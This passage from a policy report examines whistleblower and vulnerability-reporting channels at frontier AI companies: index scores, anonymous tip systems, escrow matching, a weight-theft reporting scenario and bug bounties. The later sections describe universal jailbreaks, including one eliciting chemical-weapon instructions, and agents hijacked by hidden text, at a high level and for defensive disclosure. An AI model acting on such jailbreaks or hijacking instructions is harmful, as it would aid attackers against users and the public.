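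The most detailed comparison is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute scored nine companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mostly from an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It used public documents and companies' survey answers, and gave zero wherever it had no information. The table shows the four companies that scored above 1. The last row gives their overall scores from late 2025, also from the institute.

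| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI-specific provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| **Overall, summer 2026** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** |
| Overall, late 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

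xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5 each, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. These low scores partly reflect silence. Mistral, for example, says that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel, but it has not published the policy.

All four companies score higher for their channels than for investigating the reports they receive, which fits the Gladstone account. OpenAI earned full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, while Anthropic scored zero on both. No company scored any points for measuring results, for rules on keeping and deleting records, or for outside certification. Anthropic promises monitoring and reviews in its policy, but AIWI had no details of what the company measures. Meta's 2 for governance is entirely for staff training.

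The ranking of the top three means little. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, even though OpenAI's policy says the Integrity Line lets the company reply to people without learning who they are. The institute had given OpenAI 10 on the same item in late 2025. The overall score is roughly the average of the five groups, so restoring those points would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google. OpenAI's score on another item may be too high. It got 10 for having a separate channel for reports about executives, and told the institute that people can report to a board member or committee. But the policy doesn't list the board as a reporting route, so employees wouldn't learn of that option from reading it.

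Google has told the institute more about its whistleblower policy than it has told the public. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, praised Google's transparency about the policy. In 2026, however, the institute found no public policy at Google DeepMind and based much of the company's score on what Google had disclosed in the survey.

Meta told the institute that it is developing a separate procedure for AI risks. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Unless Meta adds a route to the board, the Chief AI Officer would receive even complaints about their own conduct.

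The scores also measure written policies more than conduct. The institute notes that Meta has a reasonable policy but has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. The institute has also signed AIWI's call for publication, so these two main judges of company policies are not fully independent of each other.

### Whether staff know and trust the channel

Little good evidence exists about what AI employees think of their companies' reporting channels. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors of frontier companies, and reports that a large share did not know of or understand their company's system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would be a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation", and another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. A former insider said that managers would automatically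 learn if an employee took the training on internal whistleblowing.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower support group are probably warier than their colleagues. The interviews therefore identify worries but cannot show how common they are. The problem with training is still worth fixing because the fix is easy. If everyone has to take the course, attendance does not reveal who is thinking of reporting.

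Employees' wariness of reporting internally may be rational. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays rewards to people who report financial wrongdoing. About 75 percent of award recipients had first raised the matter inside their company, but internal reporters made up 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. The first figure covers successful tips and the second covers retaliation cases. If both described the same population, people who started inside would suffer retaliation about six times as often as those who went straight to the SEC (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25), but the real ratio could be quite different. It makes sense that internal reporters would face more retaliation, since an employer can punish only people it knows about.

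Some evidence also suggests that reporting channels help companies. A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms found that firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This is a correlation, and it may exist because well-run firms both encourage reports and break fewer laws. It is still a good reason not to treat a lack of reports as a sign that all is well.

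A company can survey its staff with a short anonymous questionnaire, preferably run by an outside firm. It could ask whether people can name a route for reporting a security flaw, whether they would use it, and what they think would happen to them afterwards. The Future of Life Institute suggests aiming for at least 70 percent of staff to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. That is a modest target, since at a company of 2,000 it would still leave up to 600 people afraid or unsure. The company should also look separately at the few teams that work with the model weights, because their answers matter most and a company-wide average can hide them.

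### What a board can track

A board cannot tell from a written policy whether the channel works, so it needs regular figures. An outside auditor could use the same figures. The Future of Life Institute recommends an independent audit at Google DeepMind and a way to audit Meta's safety framework.

The time taken to acknowledge a report is the easiest figure to collect and to fake, because an automatic reply takes a second. The company should count a report as acknowledged only when a person has read it and given the reporter a date for the next update.

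The company must report time to repair separately for each level of severity and include flaws that are still open. If it has repaired eight of ten reported critical flaws in five days each, and the other two are still open after 200 days, the average for completed repairs is five days. That looks excellent but omits the two flaws the board needs to know about. A list of every overdue critical flaw, with its age and the name of the person responsible, is more useful than any average.

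The share of reports that are anonymous is harder to interpret. A rise may mean that people have become afraid to give their names, or that people who used to stay silent have started to trust the channel. The second explanation is more likely if the total number of reports also rises and the staff survey improves. If the number of named reports falls while the number of anonymous ones stays the same, the board should suspect that people are afraid.

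What happens to people who report problems matters most and is hardest to measure. OpenAI may contact people 30 to 45 days after it closes certain kinds of cases, including retaliation and harassment, to ask whether they have suffered for speaking up. That is too early to catch a poor performance review or a missed promotion. No company met the Future of Life Institute's criterion of 12 months of monitoring. A board could compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who gave their names with those of similar colleagues after one and two years.

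Few employees will report in any given year. If 20 people report and 15 percent of staff normally leave within a year, about three of the 20 would leave anyway. There is also about a 7 percent chance that six or more would leave, at least twice the expected number, without any retaliation. A board therefore can't rely on these statistics to determine whether management retaliated. A director should read the file of every reporter who left and, if the person is willing, call them to ask why.

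## Building a reporting channel run by an outside party

An internal channel fails when the person who handles a report is implicated in it, or when the company already knows about the problem and does nothing. The employee then needs a third-party channel, where a body outside the company receives the reports. In 2025 Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, alleging that it ignored major security flaws. His complaint claims that about 1,500 engineers could copy users' data unnoticed, much as the former OpenAI researcher said any employee could copy model weights. Meta disputes his account. Psst, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in technology and government, advised Baig and found him an employment lawyer at no cost to him, according to *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network.

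Employees of AI companies have wanted outside reporting channels for some time. In an open letter of June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). They also asked companies for a verifiably anonymous way to reach their boards, regulators and an independent expert body. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings showed the risks of self-policing. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings were not about safety concerns. Koch has a stake in the argument because he leads AIWI, which offers an outside service itself.

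### Choosing a recipient

Outside recipients differ in how independent they are of the company, what they can make it do, and how well they can keep a secret.

| Recipient | Independence from the company | Power to act | Duty of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline vendor | Low, since the company pays it and receives the reports | None | Set by contract |
| Ombudsperson | Moderate, since the company pays but does not direct the work | Persuasion | Professional, but courts may not uphold it |
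| Lawyer | High, if the employee is the client | Can negotiate, sue or report for the client | Strong legal privilege |
| Nonprofit | High | Advice and publicity | A promise, unless its lawyers take the person on as a client |
| Regulator | High | Can demand documents and impose fines within its remit | Set by law, with exceptions |
| Law enforcement | High | Can search, seize and arrest | Weak, since a case may need the person as a witness |

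A hired hotline vendor helps an employee who fears that a colleague would recognize their voice or writing. The vendor takes the report, removes the employee's name and sends the rest to the company. The report may then reach the executive it is about, so reports about management should go straight to the board, as with an internal channel. The contract should also forbid the vendor from revealing a reporter's identity to anyone at the company.

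An ombudsperson listens in confidence, explains the options and can warn management about a pattern without naming anyone, but does not normally investigate. A court might not protect that confidentiality. In 1997, a US appeals court refused to let an ombudsman at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas keep an employee's conversations out of a lawsuit.

A lawyer is usually the best first contact. The law protects what a client tells a lawyer far more strongly than what someone tells a hotline, and a lawyer can pass a report to a regulator without naming the client. But few employment lawyers can judge whether a flaw in a server's access controls is serious, and a lawyer has no power to inspect anything.

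If someone has copied the weights or offered a bribe for them, it is a matter for the FBI, and speed matters more than anonymity. A company that leaves a flaw open has probably not committed a crime, but a regulator with authority over security can order it to fix the flaw. Whether the law protects the employee also depends on who receives the report. Sayidali and colleagues consider it unclear whether current US law protects an AI employee who warns a government body about a danger that is not yet illegal.

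A journalist can put more pressure on a company than most of these recipients can, but an article about an unfixed security flaw also alerts thieves to it. The press is therefore a last resort until the company has fixed the flaw.

### Monitored devices and network records

Two open-source systems show how to build an anonymous channel. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American nonprofit, maintains SecureDrop, which many news organizations use to receive documents. GlobaLeaks, which began in Italy, serves anti-corruption agencies, companies and nonprofits.

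The first threat is the employee's work laptop. A company with a serious insider threat program can record the sites its staff visit, the files they open and sometimes what is on their screens. Encryption in transit does not help if software on the device reads the message first. Psst therefore opens its reporting page with a warning that anyone on a work device or network should leave, clear the browser's cache and return on a device with no connection to the job. A personal phone with the employer's software installed does not qualify. But the employer may have logged the visit before the employee reads the warning. A company that wants to give staff a safe outside route could print the page's address in training material that everyone receives, so that nobody needs to look it up at work.

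A personal device still leaves records with the internet provider and on the channel's server. The Tor network hides the link between these records by passing traffic through a series of volunteer-run relays, with a layer of encryption for each. The first relay has the employee's address and the last has the destination, but no relay has both. SecureDrop runs as an onion service, a site that people can reach only through Tor. Its server never receives a visitor's address, so nobody can later force its operator to reveal one.

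Tor does not hide that someone is using Tor. In 2013 a Harvard student sent bomb threats through it to get out of an exam, and the university found from its records that he had used Tor on its wireless network in the hours before. An engineer who connects from the office could stand out in the same way, so they should connect from somewhere unrelated to work.

### Seized servers and anonymous replies

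Police, a court or a hacker may take the server itself. They can't read the reports on it if each one is encrypted and the host doesn't hold the key that unlocks it. The recipient creates two linked keys, publishes the one that locks messages and keeps the one that unlocks them. In SecureDrop's standard design, the unlocking key stays on a computer that never goes online. A journalist downloads the locked files, carries them to that computer on a USB stick and reads them there.

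Encryption protects stored reports better than new ones. SecureDrop has traditionally encrypted reports on its server, so an attacker who secretly controls the server could read them as they arrive. Psst encrypts reports in the visitor's browser, but the browser runs code sent by the server, which the same attacker could alter. TIME noted that this makes Psst's safe slightly more exposed than a messaging app such as Signal.

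An anonymous reporting channel also needs a way for the recipient to reply to the source. SecureDrop gives each source a random multi-word codename, and GlobaLeaks gives a 16-digit receipt. The source enters the code later to read questions and reply, without giving an email address or phone number. This matters a great deal for security flaws because the first message rarely contains everything an investigator needs. If the source loses the code, the recipient has no other way to ask them questions.

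### Documents that identify their author

A document can identify the person who sent it even when the channel works perfectly. Files carry metadata such as the author's name, the device and the time of the last edit, though software can strip most of it. SecureDrop leaves the metadata in place when a file arrives because journalists may need it to check that the document is genuine. They are expected to remove it before publishing.

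Stripping metadata from a document leaves the company's own logs intact. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, mailed a classified report to the news site The Intercept. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report and that, of those six, only Winner had exchanged emails with the site from a work computer. A company can also give each reader a slightly different version of a document, so that it can trace any leaked copy to the person who received it.

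The facts in a report also narrow down who could have written it. Suppose 40 people have read the ticket about a flaw and 12 attended a meeting about it, but only 3 did both. A report that mentions both leaves the company with three suspects. The safest report on a security flaw is therefore a short description in the employee's own words, with no attached documents and no detail the recipient doesn't need.

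### Dishonest operators and false reports

A dishonest operator could read reports early, sell them or warn the company. Keeping the key from the host does not help if the recipient who holds it is dishonest. A channel can reduce the risk by requiring two people from different organizations to unlock each report. In 2025 Psst worked with Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab on a more ambitious safeguard, which an engineer at the lab describes in detail (Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*).

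In this design, the employee's device encrypts the report to the recipient's key, splits the result into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organizations. A set number of fragments, say three of five, is enough to rebuild the encrypted report, while fewer reveal nothing. The servers release their fragments only when a matching report arrives. A single dishonest server therefore cannot read a report or release it early, and if it withholds its fragment, the others still have enough to rebuild the report. If enough servers colluded, they could rebuild the report early but could not decrypt it unless the recipient colluded with them.

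False reports call for the opposite kind of check, because the channel has to learn something about the person. The lab built prototypes of three ways to prove that someone works at a company without giving a name:

- The employee connects from the company's network while disguising the traffic as a visit to an ordinary website. The server recognizes the company's address range and issues a signed token.
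- A browser extension proves that a site such as LinkedIn has verified the employee's work email, and hides the address itself.
- The employee sends a computer-generated grocery list from a work account to a personal one. The company's mail server automatically signs outgoing mail, and this signature shows that the message is genuine.

The first method is a poor fit for AI companies. It requires the office network that Psst tells people to avoid, and several large cloud providers have blocked the disguise it depends on. Trapp acknowledges that smaller organizations often lack their own address ranges. The grocery list leaves a copy in the company's mail system, where a security team that knows about the tool could search for it. The LinkedIn method seems safest, and it also works for former employees if they verified their work email address before leaving.

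Showing that a report is true requires asking questions through the mailbox and checking the facts, which none of these methods can replace. A reporter should never be punished for an honest mistake, because few engineers can be certain about a system they see only part of.

### Keeping less for less time

Deleting records limits what can leak. The reporting software GlobaLeaks can automatically delete reports after a period set by the operator. The European Central Bank, which takes reports about breaches at banks, sorts them into protected, other and irrelevant. It does not forward irrelevant reports, and it deletes the personal data in them once the retention period ends, according to the ECB's *BRM privacy statement*.

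A channel could delete the technical details of a security flaw as soon as someone confirms that it is fixed, and keep a short note of the dates and outcome for longer. An employee who later suffers retaliation may need to prove they reported the flaw, so the channel should give them a dated receipt before it deletes anything.

### Psst's digital safe

Psst began in September 2024 and opened its "safe", an encrypted online deposit box, in January 2025. The safe runs on Hush Line, an open-source tip line. Manifund's *Re-inventing whistleblowing as collective action*, a funding page for the project, lists a $400,000 grant and $16,000 from individuals.

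A person describes the concern and then chooses whether to send it to Psst's lawyers at once, keep it encrypted until someone else deposits a matching concern, or store it privately as a date-stamped record for later. GIJN reported that the private option was still in preparation during the safe's first year, but Psst now offers it.

Psst's lawyers can decrypt what people deposit for advice or matching. People who choose to wait for a match tag their deposits with an organization, a department and a type of concern, and the lawyers compare the tags by hand. If two deposits appear to match, a lawyer opens both to check and contacts each person separately, without telling either who the other is. Only professional duty and Psst's own rules prevent a lawyer from opening a deposit before it appears to match another. The Harvard design would remove that ability, but it exists only as prototypes,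 and Psst still describes automatic matching as a feature of its next version.

TIME pointed out at the launch that an opponent could sue Psst to obtain the key. Legal privilege is the main defense, so people who ask for contact must confirm that they want legal advice. Privilege does not stop a hacker or a foreign intelligence service. TIME also described the safe as a one-way tip line that sent people to Signal to continue the conversation, although Hush Line's *Open Source Whistleblower Software Without Self-Hosting* now advertises encrypted chat.

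Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits in the safe from 55 people. Most wanted to talk to a lawyer right away, and the vast majority of new clients wanted to stay anonymous. Psst matched at least one pair. These are respectable numbers for a new service available only in English. But they cover the whole technology industry and government, so only a few of the reports can have concerned security at frontier AI companies.

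### When a report waits for a match

Psst's matching is a form of information escrow. In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that a neutral agent hold an accusation and pass it on only when a set number of people have made matching accusations. They had in mind sexual harassment, whose victims may each stay silent for fear of being the only one to speak. Callisto, an American nonprofit, built such a system for students, and Psst loosely modeled its safe on that system.

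Escrow works well against someone who harms many people, because each victim can file a report, but only a handful of engineers may know about a security flaw. Suppose each person who knows of a flaw has a 2 percent chance of reporting it openly, but a 10 percent chance of filing a report in an escrow that holds it until a second person files one, and everyone decides independently. The chance that anyone outside hears of the flaw is as follows.

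| People who know of the flaw | Open report | Escrow with two deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 20 | 33% | 61% |
| 50 | 64% | 97% |

The escrow figures are 1 − 0.9^n − n × 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1), where n is the number of people who know of the flaw. Under these assumptions, escrow helps only when n is more than six, even though it makes each person five times as willing to come forward. Willingness also tends to spread among colleagues who talk to each other, which would raise the chance of a match in a small team, but nobody has measured this effect.

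Delay is a worse problem, because a matching report that arrives after eight months is no use if somebody copied the weights in the third month. For a dangerous flaw, an escrow should release the report to a lawyer when a matching report arrives or on a date the depositor sets, whichever comes first.

Two engineers' reports of the flaw will never match if one tags it "security" and the other tags it "AI safety", while very broad tags match unrelated complaints. A manager could also exploit the system by depositing a false report about the flaw and waiting. If Psst's lawyers called about a match, the manager would learn that somebody else had reported it. Proof of employment would not stop this, because the manager does work there. A lawyer can reduce this risk by questioning each depositor closely before mentioning a match.

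### AIWI's advice and the European AI Office

Employees who mainly want to know whether they are right to worry can put an anonymous question to independent experts through AIWI's Third Opinion service. AIWI asks them to leave out confidential information. The experts can say whether a practice sounds dangerous, but neither they nor AIWI can inspect a company or order it to do anything. AIWI also refers people to lawyers who work for free and adds its own knowledge of AI. Its directory includes Psst, which it lists as open to current and former technology workers worldwide (AIWI's *Psst.org*). AIWI does not appear to have published how many people use its advice.

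The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first in the world dedicated to AI professionals. Employees, contractors, suppliers and shareholders may all use it, including people outside the EU. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people can report anonymously in any EU language and receive follow-up questions through a secure inbox. People who want to stay anonymous need to use this tool rather than the AI Office's separate complaints tool, which requires a name and contact details, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

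Three staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with anyone else. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases (Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Cases outside its powers go to the right national authority.

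These deadlines suit a long investigation better than an unfixed flaw. At a company that follows the repair times suggested earlier, a critical flaw would be fixed before the AI Office had decided whether it had authority to handle the report. The AI Office should contact the company's board within a day or two of receiving a credible report that anyone can copy a model's weights. Such reports are well within its remit, because the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and the Commission can fine them if they don't.

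AIWI says it cannot verify the promised protections in practice, and its praise is not fully independent because it advised on the wording of the policies. The tool also depends on a private supplier. The address that Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives for it belongs to Integrity Line, a commercial product that many companies use for their own hotlines. Users therefore have to trust the supplier's software as well as the three officials, though that is no reason to avoid the tool. The AI Office does not appear to have released figures on reports received or flaws fixed, and without them outsiders cannot tell how well the tool works.

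### Reporting that anyone can copy the weights

Suppose an engineer has found that any employee can copy the weights of the company's best model without setting off an alert. She reported it to the security team months ago, and nothing has changed. She should not test the flaw again, even with a harmless file, because the attempt could look like theft and would give the company a reason to dismiss her. She should also leave screenshots and internal documents where they are until a lawyer has advised her.

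She contacts Psst's lawyers from home, using her own laptop and Tor, and asks for immediate advice. She has to convince them in her first message that the problem is real and urgent, without explaining how to exploit it.

| What the first report includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Any employee with an ordinary account can copy the weights of the main model | The server, the command and the faulty setting |
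| The company would not notice the copying | Which gap in the monitoring hides it |
| The security team has known for months | The ticket number, the date and who found the flaw |
| An outside tester could confirm it with a harmless file | Any file, log or screenshot |

Even the left-hand column would be valuable to a spy, who would learn from it that bribing an office assistant would work as well as bribing one of the few people with official access to the weights. The lawyers should therefore show the report to as few people as possible, and nobody should publish it before the repair.

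The lawyers write to the board's security committee to ask for a test. The company places a dummy file of the same size beside the weights, under the same permissions, and gives an outside specialist an ordinary employee account. If the specialist gets the file out without triggering an alert, the report is correct, and neither the lawyers nor the board had to learn the method. RAND already recommends a similar exercise at SL3, so a company would struggle to call the request unreasonable.

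A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a specialist who does not know where to look may miss the flaw. The engineer can then use the mailbox to tell only the specialist which system is affected. The full details never need to leave the company, because its security team has had them for months.

If the board has not blocked the flaw within a week, the lawyers can send the same short report to the AI Office, provided the company offers the model in Europe. If the engineer sees any sign that someone has copied the weights, they should call the FBI that day.

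She is less anonymous than the technology makes her appear. She raised the flaw internally under her own name, so the company will think of her first when the lawyers write. Her identity is protected only if enough other people know about the flaw. If very few do, the lawyers should warn her before they send anything. She may then prefer to give her name and rely on whatever legal protection she has.

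### A hotline run by the government

In 2024 the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, writing in *MIT Technology Review*, called for an AI safety hotline where workers could discuss a concern with an expert before deciding whether to become whistleblowers. A government-run hotline would also have the power to follow up. There seems to be some demand for a government version. One insider in AIWI's survey wanted a channel "where you could feel certain" that sharing information was authorized and appropriate, and a private nonprofit can hardly provide that certainty.

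New York already has part of such a system. In September 2026 its attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). In November she set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws (Compliance Week, *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit*, 2026). The most important of these laws, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly.

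The arrangement also divides responsibility. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services registers developers and oversees their incident reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), while whistleblowers write to the attorney general. An engineer in California may not know whether either office can act on a flaw at her company. Staff at a single national hotline could take her report, find the right agency, and notice when workers at different companies describe the same weakness in a shared supplier.

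The strongest objection is that the hotline would collect a list of ways to steal America's most valuable AI models. The theft of federal background files from the Office of Personnel Management shows that the government cannot always protect sensitive records. An intelligence agency might also keep quiet about a flaw it could use itself. The hotline could limit both risks by accepting only a summary like the one in the engineer's first report, sending it to the company's board within a day, and deleting the technical details once the flaw is fixed.

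Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens whose right to stay depends on a visa, and they may not want to call a hotline that leads to the FBI. The hotline should therefore sit in a civilian agency, and the law should bar it from giving a caller's name to immigration or criminal investigators without the caller's consent, unless a theft is under way. The hotline should also accept reports through a lawyer, for people who do not trust this protection.

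The cost should be modest. Psst handled about 100 requests in a year from the whole technology industry and government, and the AI Office assigned three people to its tool. A pilot with a few engineers and lawyers would be enough to find out how many AI workers would call. The channel would achieve little, however, if the agency behind it could not inspect a company or order a repair, because the agency could not make a company fix a flaw it already knew about.

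## Receiving security reports from outside researchers

Many security researchers who find flaws in an AI company's website, app or models have never worked there. They have no job there to lose, but they may be sued, banned from the product or ignored. The usual arrangement is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time for repair. The practice is about three decades old. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that US civilian agencies must have a policy for it and that EU law requires it of software makers.

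### From first contact to publication

An outside researcher first needs to know where to send a report. Many companies publish this in a text file called security.txt, kept at a standard location on their website. Anthropic's file links to the reporting rules and to a form run by HackerOne, a company that handles flaw reports for others. The file also has an expiry date, so that nobody relies on outdated contact details. A company that takes reports by email should also publish an encryption key, so that only its security team can read the reports.

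The company then acknowledges the report and tries to reproduce the flaw. If the flaw is in an AI model, the company's engineers need to know the model's version, how the researcher accessed it (website, programming interface or another firm's product) and sometimes from which country. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text field.

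If the flaw is real, the company rates its severity, which determines how soon engineers repair it and often how much the researcher is paid. A repair deadline, conventionally 90 days, prevents the company from keeping the researcher silent indefinitely without fixing the flaw. After the repair or the deadline, the researcher publishes the finding, the company credits the researcher, and the flaw usually gets a number in a public catalogue so that others can check whether it affects them.

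The 90-day convention is weakening. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the disclosure period for flaws the company finds in other people's software to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for the rest. According to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), the new deadlines apply in 2027, and Anthropic shortened them because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. If attackers have a 0.5 percent chance each day of finding a flaw, their chance of finding it is 36 percent within 90 days and 14 percent within 30. At 2 percent a day, the figures are 84 and 45 percent.

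Researchers who report flaws in Anthropic's systems have less certainty about when they can publish. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, they should tell nobody about a flaw until the company gives written notice, and that clause sets no date. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Anthropic could show this by accepting the same 30 days it gives others.

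### What a bug bounty adds

A bug bounty is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. The payment attracts people who would otherwise spend their time elsewhere or sell what they find. The program needs a precise scope that lists the systems and kinds of flaw the company will pay for.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Forty percent ran a bug bounty, 16 percent accepted reports under a formal policy without paying, and 8 percent gave only a contact address. The other 36 percent had no public channel. Only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws, though about half of the companies that provide models did.

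Companies accept reports of model theft more readily than reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction, or copying a model through access to it, accepted reports of it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of those. These are small numbers, but the pattern makes sense because a stolen model costs the company money, while jailbreaks mostly harm other people.

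A policy's scope also affects researchers' legal risk. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system within stated rules, so a researcher who tests for something the company has excluded may not be covered. Outsiders depend on safe harbors because whistleblower laws mostly protect workers, and testing a system without permission can violate computer crime law. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of those that did not.

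The rules also limit what outside researchers can find. Anthropic, for instance, forbids them from phishing or otherwise tricking its staff. This is reasonable, since employees could not tell a researcher from a spy, but it means only the company can test how its staff respond to such attempts.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend safe harbors for good-faith safety research, provided the researcher follows established best practices. They want to avoid leaving nobody liable for harm. The condition is sensible, but someone other than the company should decide whether a researcher has met it.

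### Flaws with no clean repair

A jailbreak is harder to fix than a badly configured server, which an engineer can often secure by changing a setting. The company can train the model against the jailbreak or add a filter, but a variant may still work, and a stricter filter blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity filters on its model Claude Fable 5 strictly enough to block some benign uses.

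Google's policy gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks, according to Piao and colleagues: a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and fully preventing it may be infeasible. The first reason holds when a user gets a chatbot to tell rude jokes, but not when the user gets help with a weapon, because the weapon could harm other people.

A model can also respond differently each time it receives the same prompt, which makes attacks harder to reproduce. OpenAI's safety bounty (2026) pays for attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time. This threshold saves engineers from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that matter. An attack that works 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once if it is tried once on each of 50 users.

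Severity is hard to rate without an agreed scale. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. A reviewer scores how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. If the first score is zero, the overall rating is zero, so a rating can fall as existing tools improve. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

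### FAR.AI's experience

The sharpest criticism of these programs is *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an article in *AI Frontiers*. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many frontier developers before release. Even so, he finds that the companies listen but dispute how severe a flaw is, set the repair schedule themselves and don't guarantee that they will act. Reports often reached the right team only because the researchers knew somebody on it.

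Rich Barton-Cooper, who reported as an individual, had a worse experience. In October 2025 he wrote to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request. He attached redacted evidence that the model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, but got only an automatic reply. A report this serious should have reached a person, though one case doesn't show how the company treats other reports.

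Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly complain that many companies have no official way to report jailbreaks, that existing programs usually require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and that each company grades reports by criteria outsiders can't see. An NDA may stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Companies have a reason to give reports low grades, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

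They also suspect that some companies fear creating a record that could help someone sue them for negligence. But ignoring reports is a poor defense, because the researcher keeps a dated copy.

The claim that people outside the bounties have no safe route is too strong in Anthropic's case, at least now. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has an open form for universal jailbreaks that involve biological threats. But a form is of limited use if the sender never learns what happened to the report.

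In the short term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their criteria for grading reports, accept reports all year and limit NDAs to the dangerous details. Researchers could then warn governments and other affected companies before a company repairs a flaw, and describe their work in general terms afterward. An independent expert would hear appeals against a grade. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them, alert every affected company at once and pay rewards from a fund the companies finance. The plan resembles the work of CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated software repairs among companies since 1988.

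### What the main programs offer

A program that invites jailbreak testing is the closest thing to a safe harbor for the researchers who do it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted researchers a free version of the company's latest model to test. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty an ongoing program in July 2026 and doubled the top reward. The bounty's secrecy terms are broad. The NDA for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered every prompt, answer, finding and message.

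For other AI flaws, OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Google's top reward is $20,000 according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, and $30,000 including bonuses according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

| Program | What it accepts | Top payment | Who may test jailbreaks | Confidentiality |
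|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA, even after repair |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Anyone | No NDA; timing agreed with Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | NDA |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, account abuse | $7,500 | Nobody, as a rule | No NDA announced |
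| Google, AI products | Security and abuse flaws | $30,000 | Nobody | Publication possible |

Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Google asks people to use the feedback buttons inside its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons but found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer, and they received no acknowledgment.

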